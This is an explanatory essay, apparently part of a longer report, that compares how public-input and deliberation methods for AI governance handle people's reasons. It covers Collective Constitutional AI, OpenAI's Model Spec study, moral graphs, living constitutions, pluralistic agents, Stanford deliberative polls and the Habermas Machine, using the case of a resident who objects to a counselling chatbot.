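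Kahane similarly argues that philosophers who debunk an opponent's belief should first rule out that the same or a similar influence shaped their own. A manager who suspects that the night counsellor is protecting her job should therefore ask whether he is protecting his budget. Greene's test for Alice also applies to him. If he approves of every system that saves money and rejects every system that does not, regardless of how patients fared in trials, his talk of better care is probably a rationalisation.

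Supporters' reasons can also fail without anyone questioning their motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an anti-poverty programme that people justify by a shared commitment to justice. That justification weakens if other programmes reduce poverty more effectively. Similarly, the health service may justify its chatbot by the long waits at night, but it loses that justification if two more counsellors would shorten the waits further for the same money.

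Organisers who scrutinise both sides equally may find that one has worse reasons, and if so they should say so. Equal scrutiny does not settle who should carry the burden of proof. Kass would place it on those who dismiss a widespread revulsion, while someone worried about coercion would place it on whoever wants to impose a rule. Either position is defensible if its holder would keep it if the sides were reversed, for instance when residents want a chatbot and officials refuse to provide one.

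Specific evidence, such as a conflict of interest or a stated reason that the person ignores in similar cases, can justify discounting someone's verdict. A general suspicion that people rationalise is not enough, because it applies to both sides and gives no reason to prefer either. Equal scrutiny therefore need not discredit everyone, even if everyone rationalises. Officials deserve at least as much scrutiny as residents, because they choose the panel's questions and the trials it sees.

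## What do public-input exercises on AI do with people's reasons?

Most public-input exercises on AI use people's reasons as material for rules about how a system should behave. They rarely check whether a person's verdict depends on the reason she gives, and none of the five methods described here tracks people whose reasons change while their verdict stays the same. Most also leave little room for participants to say that nobody should use the system at all.

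### Votes on short statements

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Huang and colleagues described the exercise a year later in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants used Polis, a website where people post short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

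The organisers removed statements that were off-topic or repeated others. Polis divided participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the organisers kept statements with support in both. They measured this with a score, roughly the share of supporters in one group multiplied by the share in the other. A statement with 60% support in each group scores 0.36. A statement with 90% support in one group and 30% in the other scores only 0.27, although its average support is the same if the groups are equally large.

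The organisers then rewrote the surviving statements as instructions for training, so that "The AI should" became "Choose the response that". They trained one model on the public's principles and another on principles Anthropic had written. About half the ideas in the two sets of principles overlapped. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias.

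A vote on Polis doesn't record the voter's reason. Two people who agree that a chatbot should never store conversations may fear quite different things, and a reason is recorded only if somebody writes it as a statement. The counselling participant could have written three statements: that the AI should protect privacy, that it should give sound advice, and that people in distress should be able to talk to a human being. Nobody would have rebutted the first two, so she would have had no occasion to shift from one reason to another. But the organisers would have had no way of knowing that the three statements came from one objection, or that she would still object if the first two problems were solved.

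Her statements about privacy and sound advice would probably have scored well enough to become principles, since hardly anyone opposes either. If the residents were divided between people keen on AI and people wary of it, her statement about human beings might have failed because too few of the keen group supported it. The constitution would then have included the two reasons that organisers can answer and omitted the one they had not answered.

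Anthropic has since moved towards a constitution that gives reasons. Beltoft and colleagues compare the current constitution with the 2023 one, which Anthropic used for the first public version of Claude. The 2023 constitution was a list of short rules drawn partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whereas in the current one Anthropic argues for every value and rule. They object that these arguments come from the company and are addressed to the model, which weakens the link between the document and the people who use Claude.

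### Explanations as a check on proposed rules

OpenAI's 2025 study asked participants to rank four replies to each prompt and give their reasons. OpenAI chose prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is debatable, and used a model to write three of the four replies so that they reflected different opinions about how to answer. Each person judged 5 to 20 prompts.

OpenAI tested whether participants agreed with the Model Spec without having them read it. A second model ranked the same four replies as the Spec seemed to require. People agreed with that model about 80% of the time on average, and most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI warns that a different model might interpret it differently. If the figure counts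 pairs of replies, a model that ranked them at random would have scored 50%. The figure also leaves out any disagreement that none of the four replies expressed.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In the automated version, a model used participants' rankings and explanations to suggest changes to the Spec. It then used only the rankings to choose among them, keeping the changes that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model judged whether participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. The researcher picked up things that the automated version missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want a chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

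OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The change clarifies that models may write political content for a broad audience on any subject, as long as it does not manipulate people by exploiting the characteristics of an individual or group. OpenAI rejected two other proposals for now. Many participants wanted models to tailor political content more closely, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also wanted models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this, but postponed it to do more research and build safeguards first.

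The company may well have been right both times. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), another summary, notes that people may not fully weigh safety during a brief ranking exercise. But the study gave participants no chance to respond to these reasons for refusing, so OpenAI didn't learn whether their preferences would have changed. Someone who wanted tailored political content might have dropped the idea on hearing about mass targeting, or kept it and given a better argument.

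OpenAI lists other limits. Participants had to read English, they judged replies one prompt at a time without weighing principles against each other, and the analysis focused on preferences many of them shared. The company says disagreement among participants matters but left it for later research. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in, so later rounds may handle disagreement differently.

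Suppose the counselling participant had taken part and been shown a prompt in which a man writes at night that he cannot go on. Her worry about leaks would hardly have come up, because all four replies come from the same sort of system and would leave the same records. She might have ranked first the reply that gave a helpline number, and explained that a person should be talking to this man. If a researcher then proposed that models should urge such users to contact a human being, the checking model would probably have counted her explanation as support. She does support that rule, but the record would show only that she wanted the chatbot to behave better. She could not have corrected it, because nobody would have shown her the final proposals.

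### Reasons as a list of criteria

The same study also collected reasons in a more structured form, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published as a dataset in *CoVal* (2026). After ranking the replies, each participant saw six criteria that a reply might meet, such as citing evidence, and rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Software then removed criteria that were unclear, self-contradictory, too subjective to apply or largely irrelevant to the prompt, leaving about 15,000 for 986 prompts.

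Hitzig and colleagues released a full version, which keeps conflicting criteria, and a core version, which keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with one another. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full version is that the model should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is that it should include the Islamic context. The core version contains neither, so anyone who used only that version would not know that people had disagreed about whether to discuss religion.

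A criterion that a participant wrote herself also started at a disadvantage, because nobody else saw it. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Suppose the counselling participant writes that the reply should bring in a human being, and gives this the maximum rating:

10 × ⁴√1 = 10

Suppose also that 16 people give an average rating of 6 to a ready-made criterion about a warm tone:

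6 × ⁴√16 = 12

The warm tone gets more weight. If 16 people had seen her criterion and agreed with her, its weight would have been 20. So a low weight may mean that few people share a reason, or that other people were never asked about it.

The dataset offers a rare check on whether such reasons are related to people's choices. Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, some of them new to the study, rank fresh replies to 140 of the prompts. When two replies had different scores on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the criteria do contain real information about what people like. But the test cannot show that any one person's criteria drove their own choices, because each score pools the criteria of everyone who saw the prompt.

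### Looking for the value beneath a position

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman introduced moral graph elicitation in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). The method is almost the opposite of Polis. It uses a person's stated position as a starting point to look for the value the position serves.

A participant reads a question that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and says how the chatbot should respond. A second chatbot then interviews the participant. If they answer with a slogan or a rule, it asks what they would pay attention to in order to handle such a situation well, and it may ask about a time when they did. It then writes a values card, a short description of what a person who holds the participant's value looks for when making a choice.

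Participants then read about someone who used to act on one value in this kind of situation and now acts on another, and they judge whether that person has become wiser. Each yes adds a link from the old value to the new one, and these links form the moral graph. A value with many links leading to it counts as wiser for that situation. In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, 89% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not come out as the wisest.

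Of the five methods, this one would probably have moved the discussion beyond privacy soonest. If an interviewer had asked the counselling participant what matters when someone calls in despair, she might have been talking about human presence within a few minutes. Her card might have described noticing whether the caller senses that another person has chosen to stay on the line. The graph also allows for people changing their reasons. Its links are moves from one value to another, which participants judge as possible gains in wisdom, so a new reason does not automatically look like evasion.

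The method protects her verdict less. A values card is supposed to guide a chatbot's replies, and a developer could follow hers by having the chatbot transfer callers to a counsellor, or by making it sound more like someone who had chosen to stay. The second would horrify her. The interviewer is designed to look for the value behind her statement that chatbots should not do this work, and once it finds one, the method discards the statement.

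Her approval would not prove that the card was accurate, either. The people in Hall and colleagues' experiment argued sincerely for positions they had not taken, and a well-written card from a sympathetic interviewer may be just as easy to adopt. The 89% figure is good evidence that people liked the process, but much weaker evidence that the cards described what had led to their verdicts.

### What happens when somebody answers the reason?

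In the methods described so far, people vote, rank or sit for an interview, and nobody argues with them. *Living constitutions*, the proposal for a publicly written constitution for a national AI model, would instead have citizens propose provisions and a committee of citizens and developers debate them. The committee labels a provision "settled" if the debate converges, "contested" if a disagreement meets the three conditions described earlier, and "underdetermined" if the document deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because the laws of two countries conflict.

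The minority's wording of a contested provision has the same standing as the majority's, and the constitution records who proposed each, on what grounds and at what stage. Beltoft and colleagues want the same committee to draft both texts, because a separate body might draft the minority's badly. At each scheduled review, the committee may mark a provision as settled again if the disagreement has ended, or promote the minority's wording.

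This comes closer than anything else here to keeping a history of an objection. If residents objected to the use of the counselling chatbot on grounds of privacy, failed, and came back a year later on grounds of human presence, a committee that kept its records could see that the same people had objected both times. The recorded grounds could also count against them. If the committee had instead accepted their objection and listed leaks among its grounds, a later committee that was satisfied with the encryption might conclude that the disagreement was resolved, even though encryption addressed only one of the reasons for it.

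Beltoft and colleagues tested the procedure in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, assuming that the members in the developers' half of the seats were honest. The procedure kept harmful provisions to at most a tenth of the document in at least 95% of runs, as long as no more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert them. Even with no bad actors, the committee granted only 82% of genuine requests for the contested label, largely because it could not get through its queue.

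The simulated citizens do not give reasons. Each provision either has a real disagreement behind it or does not, and honest committee members correctly identify which 90% of the time. The simulation treats a request made in bad faith the same as a request about a provision nobody really disputes. It does not include sincere people who give the wrong reason for a real disagreement, so its results cannot show how the procedure would treat the counselling participant.

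Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, go further by sending an AI agent to argue on each person's behalf. In their main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget among four priorities for AI policy, each time on a different topic. In one, an AI agent asked the participant how to divide the money, followed up with two more questions, and then represented the participant in a three-round discussion with four other agents. Another AI system, the Policy Writer, drafted a budget after each round. In the second, participants joined the discussion themselves. In the third, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant and then worked alone.

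The instructions tell each agent to pay particular attention to the person's reasons. If one is proven wrong, "it may be appropriate to change your mind" about how best to represent the person. The agent may not claim that the person has really changed her opinion, and the instructions note that some people are stubborn. Even so, the default is to treat a stated reason as an actual basis for the person's view.

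In the counselling case, that default could lose the objection. Suppose the participant tells her agent that the transcripts could leak, and says nothing more in response to either follow-up question. In the discussion, another agent explains that the service deletes each conversation. Her agent may then suggest that she would probably be satisfied. At the real meeting, she was able to find two more reasons because she was there. Her agent has only a short interview to go on and must not invent views for her, so it cannot find those reasons in her place. Anthis and colleagues themselves mention the risk that the person is not present to reconsider.

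A better interview would reduce the danger, and most participants thought their agents had represented them accurately. Participants still preferred to speak for themselves, with average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, of 7.6 for taking part in person, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the Policy Writer working alone. One participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Relative to taking part in person, people liked being represented more when their agents were less cooperative.

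That preference makes sense given how agents gained influence. In nearly 6,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent moved the final budget closer to its person's wishes when told to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific percentages. Telling the agent to use step-by-step logic rather than simple appeals to emotion made no detectable difference. An objection could therefore lose ground because its agent was brief and cooperative, even if the reason behind it was good.

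Simulated participants may also agree too easily. Anthis and colleagues first had them write rules for swarms of AI agents, which are large groups that work together with little human direction. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest point allowed because everyone already agreed. The researchers then switched to budgets to force some conflict, since giving more to one priority means giving less to another. If simulated people are that easy to satisfy, a process that relies on them for testing will rarely have been tested on someone who keeps objecting.

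### Can a participant reject the AI itself?

The counselling participant's verdict was that chatbots should not counsel people in distress, and each method offers her a different way to express it.

| Method | How she could express the verdict | What would probably happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Propose it as a statement | It becomes a rule about the chatbot's behaviour if both groups support it |
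| OpenAI's study | Write it in an explanation | It counts for or against a rule that someone else proposes |
| Moral graph elicitation | Say it in the interview | The interviewer looks for a value beneath it |
| Living constitutions | Propose that the model must decline this work | The committee adopts it, rejects it or prints it as a minority view |
| Pluralistic agents | Give the whole budget to a restriction, if there is one | The group combines it with other people's priorities |

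*Living constitutions* gives her the most room. A provision requiring the model to decline to counsel people would come close to what she wants, though it is still a rule about behaviour. If the committee marked the question as contested, the model could abstain and defer to a human. Beltoft and colleagues suggest this as one option and think it is often right for high-stakes public services. She could not use the procedure to argue against having a national model, because they take that decision as already made. They argue that a country without its own constitution would be left with the norms of foreign companies. They also concede that citizens' input would be mostly consultative, because the committee has the authority.

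The budgets in the experiment with agents include some direct restrictions on AI. One education priority is that schools restrict AI so that students learn on their own. One economic priority is that labour laws protect human work from AI "even if the humans are worse than AI". Someone who chooses the labour priority has said in advance that no trial of the AI's performance will change her mind. The counselling organisers did not learn this much in an evening.

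But a share of a budget is a poor way to express a refusal. Suppose the health service asked residents to divide its money among privacy, better advice, shorter waits and human counsellors, and the participant gave all of it to human counsellors. If the group settled on 40% for counsellors and 20% for each of the others, the measure that Anthis and colleagues use would subtract half the total difference between the two budgets from 100:

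100 − ½ × (60 + 20 + 20 + 20) = 40

On this measure she got 40% of what she wanted, but if the chatbot goes into service, she would say she got none of it. The measure suits people who care how much of each thing they get, but it misdescribes the result for anyone who objects to having the thing at all.

In any case, having a representative may not change the result much. Anthis and colleagues found that, in a further 6,000 simulated discussions, the final budget scored about 75 out of 100 for matching a simulated person's wishes when that person had an agent in the group. Budgets on the same topic from groups without the person's agent scored about 69.

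The methods also differ in who is willing to take part. Moral graph elicitation and pluralistic agents both begin with an interview by a chatbot, and someone like Inzlicht's colleague, who refuses to use AI, would presumably decline. Anthis and colleagues found that people who used AI more and thought better of it were more satisfied with all three of their processes, including the one in which participants spoke for themselves and the other speakers were AI agents. Average satisfaction in such a study may be high partly because the people with the strongest objections did not take part. A health service that used a chatbot to ask residents whether a chatbot should counsel them would have the same problem, and it could not tell from the replies who had stayed away.

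## Does deliberation bring people's reasons and verdicts into line?

Deliberation usually makes people's reasons and verdicts fit together better. In 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) analysed in *How Deliberation Happens*, participants' preferences matched their beliefs and values more closely at the end than at the beginning. But people can achieve this either by changing a verdict to suit their reasons or by learning reasons that suit the verdict they came with, and researchers do not yet know how often each happens.

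### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, surveys a random sample of the public before and after they learn about a subject and discuss it. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, then discuss the proposals in small moderated groups. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. Nobody asks the groups to reach a joint decision. Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University has run more than 150 of these polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026).

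The same people answer the surveys before and after deliberation, so researchers could in principle track each person's reasons as well as their verdict. But published results mostly give averages, in which opposite changes cancel out, as they do when pollsters repeat a survey with new people.

Opinions may also change between the two surveys for reasons unrelated to the discussion, such as a scandal in the news. A control group that answers both surveys without deliberating helps account for these changes, but it does not show which beliefs affect a person's verdict.

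### The Stanford forums on AI

In October 2023, Meta and the Stanford lab held a deliberative poll on how chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals over a weekend. Another 1,108 people were in the control groups.

The participants resembled their countries' populations in many respects, but they were also willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, of whom about a third were interested and 9% took part. Weighting the results by age, gender and education cannot correct for the absence of people who wanted nothing to do with the subject.

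One of the largest changes concerned a proposal that chatbots use people's past conversations to improve the service without telling them. Participants rated it from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

| Country | Average before | Average after | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.49 |
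| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.60 |

In Germany, support fell by 0.91 points among participants and by 0.45 points among people who had not deliberated, a difference that could be due to chance. The results for the other three countries are statistically significant.

Most verdicts moved much less. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control groups on 36 proposals in each country. Only 30 of the 144 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, four of them in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven. They call the opinions that did not shift "considered judgments", since participants held on to them after hearing the counterarguments. But an average can stay steady while individuals change their minds, and someone who kept her opinion may have weighed the counterarguments or ignored them.

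Participants also said whether they agreed with eight statements about AI, and these answers come closest to a record of their reasons. In Spain, one reason became more widely accepted while support for the verdict it might have favored changed little. The share who thought that people would feel less lonely with chatbots rose from 44% to 54%. This is an obvious argument for allowing romantic relationships with chatbots, yet support for letting informed users have them rose only from 4.11 to 4.41, slightly less than in the control group.

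Criticism and approval of AI also grew together. The share of Spanish participants who agreed that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose from 53% to 64%, while the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 66% to 75%. These changes can be consistent, because people may have learned about benefits as well as faults. But an organiser who knew only that worries about bias had spread might have expected more opposition.

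These results are the closest the forum comes to showing people changing their reasons while keeping their verdicts. They are group averages, so they cannot show whether any one person did. Chang and colleagues left the analysis of participants' arguments to later reports.

Some of the proposals let participants reject a use of AI. More than 70% of participants in every country wanted chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, with no romance. But the proposals on emotional support were mainly about how chatbots should provide it. Majorities in every country, from 61% in the United States to 76% in Germany, agreed that a chatbot could use people's emotional cues to offer support if it told them it was doing so. In discussion, participants were sceptical about AI replacing human interaction and divided about its use in mental health support.

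The next forum, in October 2024, concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered 19 proposals, with about 1,000 others in control groups. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, the claim that people will feel less lonely with AI lost support during the deliberations, whereas a year earlier it had gained support in all four participating countries. The countries, the technology and the briefings had all changed, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat the outcome of one weekend as what the public would conclude anywhere.

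In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined the lab for a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives a similar account. But this openness, like the conditions people named in the survey by Mun and colleagues, may not carry over to a real product. The lab planned another industry-wide forum for 2026.

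Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI act, which covers algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as jobs, healthcare and housing. The poll involved 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The Colorado sample is so small that only large changes of opinion could be distinguished from chance.

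### Measuring whether reasons and verdicts match

Simon Niemeyer, a political scientist at the University of Canberra, and three colleagues developed the Deliberative Reason Index to measure how closely people's agreement about what to do matches their agreement about what matters, which average opinions cannot show. The index is based on the idea that these two levels of agreement should tend to be similar.

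Each participant first sorts 20 to 40 statements about the subject from "most agree" to "most disagree". These statements, which Niemeyer and colleagues call considerations, include both factual beliefs and values. The participant then ranks a few policies. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how closely the two people's sortings of the considerations correlate and how closely their policy rankings correlate. A correlation of 1 means two people gave the same order, and −1 means they gave opposite orders.

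Suppose two residents sort four considerations about the counselling chatbot: that people in distress deserve a human being, that callers wait too long, that the advice may be bad, and that records may leak. They also rank four policies: no chatbot, a chatbot only when every counsellor is busy (backup), a chatbot that answers first and transfers callers on request (first contact), and a chatbot instead of counsellors at night (replacement). The table shows the first resident's answers, the second resident's answers before deliberation, and two ways the second resident's answers might change.

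| Resident | Considerations, in order | Policies, in order | Correlations with the first resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | Human being, waits, advice, leaks | No chatbot, backup, first contact, replacement | |
| Second resident, before | Human being, waits, leaks, advice | First contact, backup, replacement, no chatbot | 0.8 and −0.4 |
| Second resident, after changing her verdict | Human being, waits, leaks, advice | Backup, no chatbot, first contact, replacement | 0.8 and 0.8 |
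| Second resident, after changing her reasons | Waits, leaks, advice, human being | First contact, backup, replacement, no chatbot | −0.4 and −0.4 |

Before deliberation, the two residents largely agree about what matters but disagree about what to do. If each pair of residents is a point on a graph, with one correlation on each axis, a perfectly consistent pair lies on the diagonal where the two correlations are equal. The distance of this pair from the diagonal is:

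|0.8 − (−0.4)| ÷ √2 ≈ 0.85

The researchers repeat this for every pair, 66 in a group of 12, and combine the distances into a group score. Random answers would score about 0, and higher scores mean greater consistency.

In the example, the distance falls to 0 if the second resident decides that a chatbot should only be a backup, or if she keeps her verdict and decides that human contact matters least after all. The index improves equally whether people change their verdicts to fit their reasons or the reverse.

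### Results from 19 forums

The largest improvement was in a citizens' jury of 12 people in Queensland, Australia, who discussed a road through the Daintree rainforest. Their score rose from −0.07 before deliberation to 0.49 afterward. Before deliberating, they agreed about many of the considerations but not about what to do with the road. Niemeyer and colleagues blame political campaigning for this, because both environmentalists and developers had made misleading claims that drew attention away from what people agreed on.

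Deliberation raised scores by about 0.11 on average across the 19 forums. Scores rose in 16 forums and fell in three, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant at the 5% level. In a Swedish study, the score rose from 0.34 to 0.53 in one deliberating group and from 0.43 to 0.67 in another, while it fell from 0.40 to 0.28 in a control group that only answered the surveys. The second group, which improved more, had drawn up its own rules for the discussion and received mindfulness training. In general, groups that did more to build trust and agree on rules at the start improved more.

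The evidence is limited because sixteen of the forums had fewer than 30 people in the analysis, only two of the studies had control groups, and none of the forums was about AI. A score can also rise because people leave. In an Australian forum on climate change, the most sceptical participants walked out when they realised that their views would not prevail, and the score then improved. If the counselling participant gave up and left, the panel's reasons and verdicts might also become more consistent.

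Niemeyer and colleagues considered whether participants were just conforming. They argue that conformity should lower the score, because it would make people agree about policies without agreeing about considerations. Participants also answered the surveys in private, and pairs who still disagreed about both considerations and policies became more consistent too. This is good evidence that people were not just copying the majority's verdict.

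A higher score does not rule out learned rationalisation. After several days of discussion, participants know which arguments usually go with which policies. A person who arrived with a firm verdict and a muddled explanation could leave with the same verdict and a standard set of arguments for it. Her score would rise even if none of those arguments were the reason she held it. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that people might unconsciously adopt a framework from the experts, but they think this is unlikely when the experts disagree, and they find no sign of it in their results. However, participants can also pick up ready-made arguments from one another.

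### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is an AI mediator designed to write a statement that everyone in a group will endorse. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas's ideal of agreement through rational discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

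Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and usually gives reasons. One language model drafts many group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predictions as if they were votes. Participants rank the leading drafts, write criticisms of the winner, and then rank revised versions.

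Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The 75 mediators had a financial incentive to write popular statements. The difference is modest, and the comparison did not include the stage in which participants criticise a draft. In other experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. In a further experiment, groups ranked revisions higher when the system had been given their criticisms than when it had not, so people were not just favouring the later statement.

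Groups were also less divided after using the machine, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions directly. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. A group that moves from a 3–2 split to a 4–1 split therefore goes from 20 points to 60 when only one person joins the majority. Support for the majority position increased after deliberation. The researchers found no sign that bias in the AI caused the shifts, but a fall in division does not show that people understand their own reasons better.

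The machine selects statements that are likely to attract support, which favours reasons people find acceptable over the reasons that actually drive their verdicts. In the counselling case, it might select a statement that people in distress should reach help quickly and that human contact matters. Supporters and opponents of the chatbot could all endorse this and still disagree about the chatbot.

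The system, like an agent speaking for the counselling participant, might at first wrongly treat a worry about leaks as her whole objection. But she is invited to criticise the draft in the next stage, and she could say then that a person in distress deserves a human being. She would not have to explain to a room of officials why she had changed the subject. After incorporating criticisms, the system also tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight.

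Critics worry about what people lose when they do not talk to one another. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational parts of deliberation. Several of the machine's developers raise similar concerns in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), accepting that a system in which participants never meet may build little trust or empathy. They add that the original design did not try to improve the quality of people's information and that statements for large groups could become bland. The model may also misinterpret people who struggle to express their views, so they suggest letting participants see and correct the model's predictions about them.

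Anthis and colleagues found that people's views on AI policy changed more when they joined a discussion with AI agents than when an agent spoke for them. An objector who lets an agent speak for her therefore has less chance to learn from the discussion.

People can feel that a process is fair without changing their verdict. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people accept decisions they disagree with. In an experiment with 181 people, some used a display that let them hear others describe experiences relevant to a policy, such as a higher minimum wage. Compared with people who had not used the display, they rated the process as more legitimate and the other participants as more rational, even though every participant saw decisions that went against their wishes.

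### When discussion pushes people further apart

Group polarisation is the tendency of people who already lean one way to become more extreme in their position after talking to one another. Residents who are mildly against the chatbot may leave a discussion strongly against it, partly because most of the arguments they hear are on that side and partly because nobody wants to seem less committed than the others. Each person would then have more reasons and a firmer verdict that matched them, even though the group had heard mainly one side of the case. For this reason, Niemeyer and colleagues reject changes of opinion as a measure of good deliberation.

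Deliberative polls try to prevent polarisation with random groups, balanced briefings and experts who disagree. In the 2023 forum, people who used chatbots and people who did not generally moved closer together, which is the opposite of what happens when like-minded people talk among themselves. Yet some of the results resemble polarisation. In Spain, ten of the statistically significant shifts were on proposals rated from 0 to 10, and in nine of these the average started above the midpoint and rose. Good arguments for positions that participants were already inclined to accept would have the same effect. Testing for polarisation would require comparing each small group's starting position with its change, because a national average combines groups that lean different ways.

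Research cited by Tessler and colleagues also gives mixed evidence on citizens' assemblies, which made opinions more alike in some cases and more polarised in others. AI assistance may improve a conversation without changing opinions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave some people in divisive online conversations an AI assistant that suggested ways to word their messages. The partners of those with the assistant rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents speak, but policy positions did not detectably change.

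Sacred values present a different difficulty, because a deliberative poll asks participants to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of every proposal. Tetlock's experiments showed that people can be offended when someone weighs a sacred value at all. A participant who thinks that machines must never comfort the dying may think it is a mistake to treat the question as one of pros and cons. None of the Stanford results on AI separates people with sacred values from the rest, so they cannot show whether deliberation softens or hardens such values.

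Citizens' assemblies have nevertheless dealt with subjects that many people hold sacred, including abortion in Ireland. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that people in a deeply divided society such as Northern Ireland can accept that the other side's concerns about identity are valid without sharing them. Such acceptance is a more realistic aim than agreement, and it resembles the symbolic concessions that calmed absolutists in Ginges and colleagues' research. It is also compatible with the Deliberative Reason Index, because two people can be fully consistent while disagreeing about everything.

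### Do people uncover their reasons or learn new ones?

Learning seems to explain more of what happens in these forums than uncovering existing views does, because many participants arrive with few views to uncover. In the 2023 forum, 23.5% of American participants had no opinion beforehand on whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should answer questions on other subjects, and 12.9% had none afterwards. The share of participants who knew that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it produces false information rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in Germany, Spain and the United States. Chang and colleagues found that gains like this mostly replaced "don't know" answers, not mistaken ones. People who are still learning what a technology does are probably working out their reasons during the discussion. The Queensland jury is a better example of uncovering, since its members already agreed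 on much of what mattered before they saw how it applied to the road.

Deliberation may teach people to give reasons that are more acceptable but do not motivate them, though there is less evidence for this. Participants have to explain themselves to strangers, and under much less pressure than that, Royzman's students dropped reasons they still believed. Niemeyer and colleagues also found that, on complex subjects, scores tended to be lower in forums with the most influence over a decision. They suggest that people behave more strategically when they have a chance to exercise power. The finding rests on few forums, and the difference was clear only between those with the most and the least influence, but it applies to forums such as a panel that decides whether a health service may use a chatbot.

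This uncertainty will also affect the evaluation of AI systems if *DeliberationBench* is widely adopted. *DeliberationBench* uses the results of four American deliberative polls, including the 2023 forum, as a standard for judging how language models influence people's views. Those polls can show where opinions moved after balanced discussion, but not whether the people who changed their minds had found the reasons that mattered to them.

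A reason that someone learns during the discussion can still become the reason they object. If the counselling participant first heard the argument about human presence in her small group, it might now be why she objects, or it might only help her defend her objection. She would give the same answers in the final survey either way, so to tell which, the organisers would have to ask whether she would still object if a counsellor stayed on the line with every caller.

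## How should a process handle an objection whose reason changes?

A process should count an objection in full even if the person changes her reason, because the change is weak evidence about whether she is sincere. Organisers should use the reasons to find out what to fix. To learn whether their answers made any difference, they have to ask the same questions before and after answering. Each simpler policy favours some people at the expense of others.

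### Four simpler policies

Organisers could count verdicts and ignore reasons, as an election does. This takes little effort, and it gives someone who struggles to explain an objection as much influence as a fluent speaker, but the organisers learn nothing about what to change. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes three imaginary people who give the same survey answer against immigration. One cannot find a flat. Another is fond of his immigrant colleagues but thinks that immigration has become "excessive". The third absorbed her view from her family and has hardly thought about it. Building homes might satisfy the first person, but organisers who only counted verdicts would not learn that. Counting verdicts also favours whichever side has more people on the panel, which gives whoever recruits the panel a good deal of power over the result.

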